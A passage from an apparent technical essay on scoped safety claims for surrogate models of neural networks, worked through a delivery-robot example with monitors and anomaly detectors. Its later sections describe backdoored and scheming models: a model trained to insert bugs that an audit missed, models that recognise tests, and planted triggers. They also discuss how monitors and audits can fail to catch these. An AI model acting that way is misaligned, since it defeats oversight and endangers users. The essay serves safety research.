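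Suppose the robot spends 2% of its time outside D, mostly because of sprinklers and sudden showers. Suppose also that no input in D is more than five times as common on the delivery routes as in the tests, and that e is at most 0.1%. The bound is then 2% + 5 × 0.1% = 2.5%.

At ten decisions a second, the 2.5 percent bound allows up to 900 disagreements an hour. The true rate could be far lower, because the bound counts every input outside D as a disagreement and places all the disagreements inside D on the inputs that the tests most underrepresented. Time outside D accounts for most of the 2.5 percent. Running ten times as many tests without a disagreement would lower e to 0.01 percent but the bound only to 2.05 percent. Halving the time outside D, for example with a monitor that stops the robot there, would instead lower the bound to 1.5 percent.

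| Claim and evidence | Bound on disagreement in use | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped claim, tested | Q(outside D) + w × e | 2.5% |
| Scoped claim, proved | Q(outside D) | 2% |
| All-input claim, proved | Zero for any Q | 0% |
| Unqualified claim, resting on the same tests | None, because the claim names neither D nor P | No number |

The evidence supports only a bound of 2.5 percent on how often the models disagree on the pavement, which is 25 times the bound of 0.1 percent for the tests. Someone who hears only the test figure will probably expect the same rate on the pavement.

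In the earlier example, a person is in the path in only 2 percent of moments, so a 2.5 percent bound over all moments is consistent with a network that never brakes for anyone. To rule this out, the engineers have to repeat the calculation with P and Q restricted to moments when a person is in the path. If the three numbers come out the same, the network fails to brake in at most 2.5 percent of those moments. That limit is meaningful, but surely too high for a robot among pedestrians unless something else also prevents collisions.

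The factor w is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The robot almost never receives the same sensor values twice, so the engineers have to group inputs into kinds and compare how often each kind occurs. They also have to look for kinds that the tests missed. According to the robot's scope statement, there are no recordings of metal covers in low sun. If the robot encounters such covers in use and D includes them, no finite w exists and there is no bound. The engineers can either record some or exclude them from D. If these covers account for another 0.5 percent of moments, excluding them raises the bound to 3 percent.

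### What one counterexample does

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could undermine a claim. An input on which the list brakes and the network moves is an unusually clear defeater, but its effect depends on the claim.

If someone finds such a disagreement on a camera image of random noise, the all-input claim is false, even though no working camera would produce the image, and the engineers must use a scoped claim instead. A claim limited to D is unaffected if D excludes random noise. If the image instead shows dry pavement in daylight, the claim that the models agree on every input in D is also false. A claim about the rate of disagreement still holds once its number is updated. One disagreement in 3,000 tests raises e to about 0.16 percent and the robot's bound from 2.5 to 2.8 percent.

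If a claim is unqualified, nobody can tell whether a counterexample refutes it. The makers may reply that they never meant to include random noise, which sounds reasonable, but they could later say the same about wet evenings. They can keep the claim after any number of counterexamples by shrinking its unstated domain each time.

Makers of a scoped claim can do this too, but they have to do it in writing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists warning signs that a safety case is coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts. It includes the prompt, "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" For a surrogate, the sign would be a domain that shrinks after every failed test.

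Barrett and colleagues tested their method on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. The company wants an AI coding agent to write some of its product code. The team narrowed the question twice, first from general use of the AI model to use by product developers, and then from deploying the agent to funding further work on controls. They also expanded the system under study to include code review and physical limits on the robots, so that something would still protect people if harmful code got through. They listed 18 defeaters, each with a target, a status and a severity, and left most open. They treat an open defeater as a sign of missing evidence, which doesn't necessarily mean the case will fail.

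The delivery robot's engineers could narrow their decision in the same way. A bound of 2.5 percent might justify a trial with a person walking beside the robot, even if it cannot justify unsupervised deliveries.

### Limited claims in safety cases

A safety case concerns a given use in a given environment, so safety engineers accept claims with limits, but they expect an explanation of how hazards outside those limits will be handled.

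RobotCorp's safety case shows one way to provide it. Its main claim is that the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allows 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. The team argues only the scheming part and leaves the other two to separate safety cases. A reader can see what the argument leaves out, where to look for it, and how much risk each part may contribute. Barrett and colleagues concede that they have not derived the 1 in 10,000 target or gathered the evidence for the new controls. The delivery robot would similarly need either a separate argument for wet evenings or a rule against delivering on them.

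Stated limits also help people who want to reuse a claim. The RobotCorp team had hoped to build on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. But that case concerned deployment inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt a practice from railway engineering and publish "safety application conditions", which list the assumptions under which a claim about a component holds and what the buyer must do to keep them true. A declared domain can likewise list the assumptions behind a claim about a surrogate and what its users must do to keep them true.

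Even a well-scoped claim can come too late to improve the network. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished model. In aviation, they argue, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". On this view, a surrogate is most useful early in development. If the rule list suggests that the network ignores its distance sensor, the engineers can investigate and retrain the network before anyone proposes to deploy it.

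A surrogate can also support just one part of a safety argument. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, studied a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They calculated how strongly each input influenced the predictions on average across the dataset. The patient's level of sedation and the oxygen setting ranked highest, as clinicians would expect, while ethnicity and gender had almost no influence. In the safety argument, this result supports the claim that the network relies on clinically sensible factors.

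The claim that a surrogate matches its network within a declared region is weaker than the claim that it matches on every input, so it needs less evidence but rules out fewer failures. Jia and colleagues list surrogates among the methods that can contribute to safety arguments, but conclude that explanations, though valuable, are not sufficient to assure safety. They add that engineers should generate new explanations whenever they update the model.

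### Simplifications that are "true enough"

The rule list is false as a literal description of the robot's network, because the network contains numerical weights and no list of rules. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls inaccuracies that help people understand something "felicitous falsehoods", and Barrett and colleagues apply her idea to safety cases. They distinguish felicitous falsehoods from assumptions, which people accept for the sake of an argument and which may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate, because the inaccuracy brings out some important structure. People making a safety case may use one if they can show that the simplification is true enough for the decision at hand.

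The twelve rules could be true enough for approving dry daytime deliveries because, if the scoped claim is true, their inaccuracy doesn't change any braking decision in that domain. They might not be true enough for predicting what happens when someone disconnects a sensor. Nobody can judge whether they are true enough in general, because that depends on the decision they are used for.

Barrett and colleagues tested four simplifications related to the Google DeepMind case:

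- An AI system's ability to act by stealth is like a person's.
- Oversight works as well on AI systems as on people.
- Situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, consists of exactly three parts.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of them qualified. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the one about oversight with specific controls. This was a twelve-week exercise about an invented company, so we can't infer from it how often simplifications in real safety cases would pass. But it shows that a simplification can make an argument easier to follow without being true enough to rely on. Someone still has to show that the inaccuracy is harmless, and a scoped claim defines "harmless" by naming a tolerance and a domain.

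### Confidence in the argument

The probability stated in a claim, such as a disagreement rate of at most 2.5 percent, is separate from how confident people are that the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a weather forecast in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, so the 95 percent describes how reliable the forecasting is rather than the weather. Barrett and colleagues add that developers can choose between a very strong claim in which they have less confidence and a weaker one in which they have more.

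Confidence in an argument falls as it gains parts that must all be true. The same paper examined a small, seven-component piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. For 95 percent confidence in the overall claim, each component needed about 99.3 percent confidence, because seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to 4.9 percent. Multiplying the seven confidence levels, which assumes they are independent, gives almost the same answer.

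The safety argument for the robot has three premises. If the engineers are equally sure of each, they must be about 98.3 percent sure of each to be 95 percent sure of the conclusion. Suppose instead that they are 99 percent sure that the list is safe, 98 percent sure that the network agrees with it in the domain, and 97 percent sure that the robot will stay in the domain. They can then be about 94 percent sure of the conclusion. If they claimed that the list matches the network on every input, the argument would no longer depend on the robot staying in the domain. If they have not proved that claim and think it only 50 percent likely to be true, they can be only about 50 percent sure of the conclusion. With a proof, they could be close to 99 percent sure.

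These figures are easier to calculate than to justify. Barrett and Fox's team found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and thought much of the benefit came from the improvements people make to a safety case while trying. The team also notes that the calculation could assign higher confidence to arguments in which several independent lines of evidence support the same claim.

### Hazards outside any declared domain

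The most serious objection to scoped claims is that the worst hazards may lie outside any domain people would think to declare. Engineers declare domains where they can collect data, but a catastrophe may begin with an input nobody has imagined. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries and known ways of failing. Modern AI systems often have neither, because their behaviour varies with the prompt and people discover some of their abilities only after training.

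Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers trained a model that would put bugs into code only after using the same external memory file in several separate sessions. Anthropic's alignment audit, a series of tests meant to uncover such behaviour, did not detect it. In three earlier exercises, the audits had caught misbehaving models, though not all of them. Anthropic explains that neither the audit nor the company's current use of its models created the conditions that trigger the behaviour. A real model with this flaw would do no harm until that use changed, for instance when someone introduced a new tool.

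In the terms of the robot's argument, the deployment premise was true during the audit, but a routine software change could make it false. A surrogate fitted to the audited inputs would have matched the model on all of them and still left out the harmful behaviour.

The bound also assumes a fixed deployment distribution, but an attacker who knows of a hidden trigger can present it on purpose. An input that almost never occurred in the tests can then become as common as the attacker likes, so past frequencies no longer limit w or the share of inputs outside D. A deceptive model might also detect tests and behave differently during them. The tests would then support claims only about inputs that the model classifies as tests, rather than about the declared domain.

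The bound also counts all disagreements equally. Anthropic notes that for some kinds of sabotage, most of the harm may come from rare opportunities with large consequences. In that case, a domain that covers 99.99 percent of use could leave out most of the risk.

One reply is to limit exposure by having the robot stop whenever it leaves the domain, or by making it too light and slow to injure anyone. What the network would do outside the domain then matters less. This works for conditions the robot can detect, such as speed, but not for a trigger that resembles an ordinary input, like a small sticker on a lamp post on a dry, bright day. That trigger lies inside the domain, so a proof of the scoped claim would rule it out, but tests on random trips could easily miss it.

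Engineers can also widen the domain to include the most harmful inputs, even if they are rare. They could stage thousands of situations with children, costumes and stickers on the pavement instead of waiting for them to occur. Evidence about dangerous inputs then no longer depends on how often they occur. However, it is difficult to make staged situations realistic. Anthropic points out that data from real use avoid the problem of models recognising tests, but may be less varied and less adversarial than staged tests.

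For some hazards, evidence that does not involve a surrogate is better. The audit missed the model trained to insert bugs, but Anthropic's monitoring of model activity detected the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. RobotCorp's safety case includes physical limits that hold whatever the code does. A bumper that cuts the delivery robot's power on contact would also reduce the harm from a hidden trigger, even if nobody found the trigger.

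These replies do not fully answer the objection. A scoped claim that has been tested cannot by itself support the conclusion that no catastrophe will occur. But removing the scope would not help, because the tests would still cover the same inputs. The objection is a reason not to rely on surrogates alone for such hazards, and to want proofs that cover more inputs.

### The case for seeking all-input claims

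A proved all-input claim would guarantee zero disagreement under any deployment distribution, including one an attacker chooses, and would cover inputs nobody has thought of. It would require no weather records or monitor, and it would still hold if the robot moved to another city, as long as nobody changed the network or the list. Even a failed proof attempt can be useful, because if the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers have a specific input to study.

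Engineers can sometimes make such a claim achievable by changing the system. For example, a simple program could check the speed reading before it reaches the network and stop the robot if the reading is above 2 metres per second. The network would then never receive a higher speed, so a claim limited to speeds up to 2 metres per second would cover every speed at which the network operates. This works for any condition that a program can test exactly, but whether the pavement is dry is not such a condition.

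Proofs may also become easier to produce. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. It is unclear how much this will help with neural networks, since programmers can usually say what each part of a program should do, but nobody can do that for the weights of a trained network. Easier proofs also would not help with a false claim, and the claim that a simplified network matches the original on every input is usually false.

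All-input claims therefore look most promising for small networks, loose tolerances and one-way agreement. Researchers can also pursue them for larger models, but until they have a proof, they should report the domain their evidence covers.

### How laboratories use interpretability evidence

Anthropic's risk reports from 2025 and 2026 rely less heavily on interpretability than the robot's argument relies on its surrogate. Researchers look inside a model for signs of trouble, and the reports combine what they find with behavioural tests, monitoring and evidence about training.

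The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied its assessment to future models, but only within a specified scope.

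In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes a claim that is scoped in substance, with "the contexts we studied" as its domain. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic thinks they would likely, though not certainly, have found misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think they would probably have found misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied. It also says that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from those alone, and compares this with neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

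One tool in that investigation shows why the researchers wanted other evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method uncovered cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

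Anthropic's researchers not only read Claude Mythos Preview's activations but also intervened on them. They suppressed internal signals related to recognising tests, then repeated many of the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This is some evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend on recognising a test. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misalignment of this kind, and that it did not apply the method in the most realistic tests.

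By August 2026, Anthropic's safety argument treated broad and narrow misalignment separately. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but for severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

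Outsiders have had uneven access to the evidence behind such claims. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR nonpublic information in writing and in conversation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot confirm what researchers saw inside a model or on which inputs.

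Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It made this change partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

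Explaining an incident requires a much narrower claim than monitoring a model. Investigators need an account that is accurate for the inputs that led to the incident, and they can test that account by changing those inputs or the model's activations. A monitor has to work on every input the model receives in use, including those from situations that did not exist when developers tested the monitor.

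## Detecting inputs outside the domain and deciding what to do with them

A safety claim limited to a declared domain protects people in use only if someone notices when it stops applying. For example, if the delivery robot's safety argument covers only dry pavement and a sprinkler wets the pavement undetected, the robot will keep driving even though the argument no longer applies. A domain monitor checks inputs while the system runs and flags those outside the declared domain.

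*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) groups monitors by whether they check the declared operating conditions, look for inputs unlike the training data, or look for signs of an impending mistake in the network's internal states or outputs. Separate research communities developed these methods, and each method covers only part of the risk. Mechanistic anomaly detection also examines the network's internals, but it checks whether the network produced its output in an unusual way, even when the output looks right.

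### Checking the declared conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured values with the limits in the scope statement. The robot can check its speed, the light level, the rain record and the sensor self-tests ten times a second. Engineers can read such rules and predict when they will raise an alarm. Teams that run machine-learning systems write similar rules for their data. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) gives the example of checking that a customer's age is between 0 and 120.

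These checks catch only conditions that someone has thought to measure, so they miss water from a sprinkler. They can also miss a wrong value that looks plausible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is believable on either scale, so a range check would accept it.

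Checks on conditions also miss disagreements inside the domain. Running the list of twelve rules takes almost no computing, so the robot could detect these disagreements by running both models and comparing their decisions. It could also brake whenever either model outputs "brake". Its safety inside the domain would then depend only on the list. Outside the domain, where nobody has shown that the list is safe, both models can wrongly output "move", so the robot would still need a domain monitor. The calculations below assume that the robot follows only the network.

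### Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs

A statistical monitor needs no list of conditions. Engineers give it examples of familiar inputs, and it scores each new input by how much it differs from them. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which engineers often apply to the network's activations. If the familiar activations have mean m and covariance matrix C, the score of a new activation vector h is

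√((h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m)).

Some detectors flag inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. A departure of 10 from the mean counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 where it is 10. Other detectors flag inputs on which the network gives its own answer a low probability.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that such detectors test whether an input produces unusual activations or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution. The features a network learns for its task may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, the robot's network might learn no feature for how shiny the pavement is, so wet pavement would produce ordinary activations and no alarm. The best distance measure also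 depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which engineers don't have in advance.

Engineers usually fit the detector to the network's training data, which can be the wrong choice for a surrogate. If the braking network's training data included wet pavement, the detector would treat wet pavement as familiar, even though the engineers have compared the surrogate with the network only on dry pavement. A detector for a scoped claim should be fitted to inputs from the declared domain.

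In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) built a statistical monitor into a simulated line of vehicles that follow a leader and read traffic signs. The monitor uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values in one distribution must move to produce the other. If every pixel value is 10 units higher than before, the distance is 10. The monitor calculates this distance for each of the three colour channels and uses resampling to estimate how often a distance at least that large would arise by chance. It flags the input if the estimate for any channel is 1 percent or less, so up to about 3 percent of ordinary inputs could set off an alarm.

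### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether the network produced its output through its usual internal computation. If it worked reliably, it could catch inputs that contain a hidden trigger but meet every declared condition, such as the sticker on a lamp post on a dry, bright day.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture for a different reason, namely that a thief is going to tamper with the cameras.

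ARC wants to explain, from the model's weights, why the model so regularly predicts a safe diamond on the training data. A monitor would then test whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. The explanation may combine many mechanisms, and nobody knows in advance which are harmless. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering, and calls a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity. The monitor raises an alarm if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for a new prediction.

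Suppose the robot's network brakes because of the camera in 90 percent of training cases, the distance sensor in 9.8 percent, a bumper switch in 0.1 percent and an electrical glitch in 0.1 percent. With ε at 1 percent, a plausibly good set can leave out either the glitch or the bumper switch. The monitor therefore flags a decision that only the glitch explains, but it also flags a decision that rests on the bumper switch, which is a good reason to brake.

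ARC considers such false alarms manageable and worries more about harmless novelty. If the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, and an AI system later stops a thief with a clever new defence, the monitor may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, the diamond's presence explains both the picture and the plate's reading, whereas a thief has to fake each separately. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

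One critic doubts that anyone can distinguish harmless from harmful novelty, and expects frequent false alarms from changes as small as a thief using a different type of drill. A deceptive model could instead go undetected, because it may behave well in training and badly in use for the same underlying reason, which is to gain power. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to cover both would miss the bad behavior, while a narrow one would flag too many harmless inputs.

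This criticism matters less for a scoped claim about mechanism. If the network brakes correctly for a reason the engineers have never studied, the surrogate may not explain that decision, and an alarm that withdraws the explanation is correct. The alarm becomes a harmful false alarm only if the robot treats it as a sign of danger and stops.

### Tests of mechanistic detectors

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on behaviour they planted themselves. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on harder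 questions with new names. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random unusual case above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. They averaged 0.53 when the larger model judged whether a text was positive or negative, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so combining them may add little protection. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the same research group, reports that methods based on the effects of a model's components did not consistently beat methods that used only activations. Detectors did better when they evaluated inputs in batches instead of one at a time.

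*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new input relies on the same mechanism as a set of trusted inputs, on which the network is known to work normally, without comparing activations. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights and, after each change, records how strongly the network still favours its original answer on the new input and on each trusted one. These scores should rise and fall together for inputs that rely on the same mechanism, so the method flags the new input if its scores correlate weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

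The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour must leave ordinary performance intact, or people would notice it, so it has to depend mainly on combinations of weights that hardly affect ordinary inputs. In a network with about 12,500 weights, 208 combinations, or directions, accounted for 90 percent of the squared sensitivity to weight changes on ordinary images. On images with a planted trigger, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share.

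The main tests used image classifiers whose training data contained planted triggers. The defence score is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success from 100 to 10 percent and normal accuracy from 94 to 90 percent scores 0.93. The best version of the new method that judges inputs one at a time also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, while the next best method averaged 0.83. In a language model that misbehaved only when a biography described a software engineer, the new method scored 0.98 on the ranking measure that Johnston and colleagues used, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76.

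The defence scores are probably higher than a user would get, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave every detector with a continuous score the alarm threshold that maximised its result, whereas engineers have to set the threshold without seeing the attacks. The averages also come from models in which 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger. At 0.1 percent, the method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, not far above using no defence, though weaker attacks may also leave less for a defence to remove.

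The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The method needs inputs whose internal processing someone already trusts. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the ranking score of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

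Lyons Keenan and colleagues also separated correct from faulty arithmetic perfectly in the kind of model that Johnston and colleagues studied. Their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so they did not test the step from easy to hard questions, which is closer to using a system in new conditions. On a standard test with unfamiliar images, the method was competitive but not always the best. In one classifier, unfamiliar images and images with a trigger formed separate clusters, but someone who finds a new cluster in use still has to work out whether it is harmless.

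### What a monitor does to the robot's numbers

Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to give a detector measurable targets, such as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Suppose the robot's monitor catches 95 percent of inputs outside the declared domain, raises false alarms on 1 percent of inputs inside it, and makes the robot stop safely at each alarm. The robot spends 2 percent of its time outside the domain, so the monitor misses 5 percent of 2 percent, or 0.1 percent of all inputs. The bound on disagreement from the safety argument falls from 2.5 percent to

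0.1% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.6%.

How many alarms are true depends on how often the robot leaves the domain.

| In 100,000 moments | 2% outside the domain | 0.1% outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,900 | 95 |
| Missed outside inputs | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 980 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 66% | 9% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns. But on the routes where the robot rarely leaves the domain, fewer than one in ten alarms is true, because almost every input is inside the domain, where any alarm is false.

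A more sensitive setting might catch 99 percent of inputs outside the domain but raise false alarms on 5 percent of those inside it. If 2 percent of inputs are outside the domain, this setting would lower the bound only from 0.6 to 0.52 percent, and just 29 percent of alarms would be true. More testing would help more, because most of the bound comes from possible disagreements inside the domain. At the original setting, ten times as many tests without a disagreement would lower the bound to 0.15 percent.

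The 95 percent detection rate also needs evidence. If the monitor catches all of 59 independently sampled inputs from outside the domain, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of such inputs. This result holds only for the mixture of inputs they sampled. A monitor that catches all rain but no sprinklers could pass if sprinklers were rare in the sample, and then miss every sprinkler beside a park lawn. The engineers have no detection rate for kinds of input that nobody has thought of, so they should assume that the monitor misses them.

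### Responses to an alarm

An alarm means that the scoped claim may no longer apply, but it does not show that the network will fail. Hodge and colleagues point out that systems can handle unfamiliar situations safely, although a safety case written for the declared domain cannot guarantee it. The right response depends on what the surrogate was supporting.

If the surrogate is the main reason for letting a machine act, the machine should fall back to a safe action when an input is outside the domain. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use six response levels, from normal driving through caution and deceleration to emergency action. The last level, for an unreliable sign classifier, switches the vehicle to a simpler form of cruise control. Their system combines the monitor's result with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensor data, so the effect of an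 alarm can vary.

The delivery robot's fallback is to stop, which is safe on most pavements but not halfway across a road. Frequent false alarms would also make the robot useless. At ten decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about one false alarm every ten seconds on average. The robot could wait for three alarms in a row before stopping, but that would delay its response by 0.2 seconds, during which it travels up to 0.4 metres.

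Another response is to keep the network running but withdraw the explanation. This makes sense if other evidence shows that the network is safe. For example, if separate tests show that the robot brakes well in the rain, it can keep delivering while its log marks the decisions that the twelve rules should not be used to explain. If the rules were the only evidence of safety, withdrawing the explanation does not reduce the risk, and the bound on disagreement stays at 2.5 percent.

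Sending the case to a person works only when there is time to review it. Nobody can review ten decisions a second, but a remote operator can look at the camera picture after the robot has stopped. If nine alarms in ten are false, the operator may start approving everything. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using a fast monitor to find suspicious inputs and a slower one to confirm them. Suppose the second monitor keeps 95 percent of true alarms and dismisses 90 percent of false ones, independently of the first. With 0.1 percent of inputs outside the domain, the share of alarms that are true rises from 9 to 47 percent, but the overall detection rate falls from 95 to 90 percent.

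Engineers can also save the flagged inputs, compare the list with the network on them, and collect more data of the same kind. This doesn't help the robot at the moment of the alarm, so they need to combine it with another response. If the list and the network agree on wet pavement too, whoever has authority over the domain can consider widening it. If the engineers instead retrain the network on the new data, their evidence about the old network no longer supports the claim, so they have to test the list again and check that the monitor still works.

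### Drift inside the domain

Some changes raise w, the largest factor by which any input is more frequent in use than in the tests, without setting off any membership check, because no single input is unusual. Suppose a school opens on one of the robot's routes. The pavement is still dry, the light is good and the robot keeps to its speed limit. But crowded moments, which made up 2 percent of the test inputs and 10 percent of those on the old routes, now make up 20 percent. This raises w from 5 to 10 and the bound, with the monitor running, from 0.6 to 1.1 percent.

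Engineers can detect this only by looking at many inputs together. Among 400 independent moments on the old routes, they would expect about 40 crowded ones, with a standard deviation of 6. Finding 80 would be clear evidence of a change. As with the agreement tests, each moment should come from a different trip. The engineers also need to make the comparison over both short and long periods, because changes can be sudden or gradual. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a lighting failure in a warehouse and plants growing around a farm robot.

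Fidelity is easier to track than accuracy because nobody needs to know the right answer. The engineers can run the list and the network on recordings from recent trips and count the disagreements. Finding none in 3,000 independent moments from the past month would give the same 0.1 percent bound as the original tests, but for actual use, so they don't need to estimate w. To predict the disagreement rate on next month's routes, they still have to consider how the mixture of inputs might change.

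The list and the network can also agree perfectly after the right answer has changed. If the city starts requiring delivery robots to stop for cyclists as well as people on foot, both may still output "keep moving" when a cyclist is in the way. Comparing their outputs would not reveal the error, so the engineers have to check the rules again whenever the requirements change.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide an operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day. They keep a separate estimate of a component's failure rate in each situation and weight it by how often the situation occurs. The robot's engineers could do the same with disagreements. Suppose the rate is at most 2 percent in crowded moments and 0.06 percent in all others, which gives about 0.1 percent on the test inputs. On the school route, the weighted rate is at most

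20% × 2% + 80% × 0.06% = 0.45%.

The cruder calculation, w × e, assumes the worst case and gives 1 percent. The separate estimates also show that the engineers should test crowded moments next.

Herd and colleagues also record how uncertain each estimate is. With two possible outcomes and their usual setting, the uncertainty after n observations is 2/(n + 2). It is 1 before any observations, 0.1 after 18 and 0.01 after 198, so the system marks an untested situation as unknown instead of giving it a reassuring average. If the system is only 70 percent sure which situation it is in, it counts the observation as 0.7 of a case for that situation and divides the remaining 0.3 among the alternatives.

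The method assumes the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If the crowds in the tests were adults and the crowds outside the school are small children, the estimate for crowded moments could be badly wrong. Comparing the list with the network on recordings from outside the school might reveal the problem, but counting crowded moments would not.

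## Who defines the domain, and who changes it when deployment shifts

The bound on disagreement for the delivery robot depends on the share of inputs outside the declared domain, the disagreement rate (e), and the factor by which an input can be more common in use than in the tests (w). In a real project, different organisations would usually hold these numbers. The people who build the surrogate measure e, but only the company that runs the robots sees how often they leave the domain. Estimating w takes both sets of records, so neither can calculate the bound alone. Whoever sets the domain's boundary also changes the numbers the others must use.

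### What each party knows and gains

Suppose that five parties have a say in the invented robot's domain.

| Party | What it knows best | What it gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's builder, a contractor that wrote the twelve rules | How it fitted and tested the list, and where the list failed | A high agreement rate to show customers |
| Network's developer, the robot's manufacturer | The training data and the planned updates | Approval for as many uses as possible |
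| Deployer, a delivery company | Its routes, its weather and what goes wrong on them | Robots that keep moving |
| Independent assessor, a test laboratory | How similar claims have failed elsewhere | Repeat business, and a reputation for finding mistakes |
| Regulator, a transport authority | Accident reports from every operator | Fewer accidents, and little or nothing from extra deliveries |

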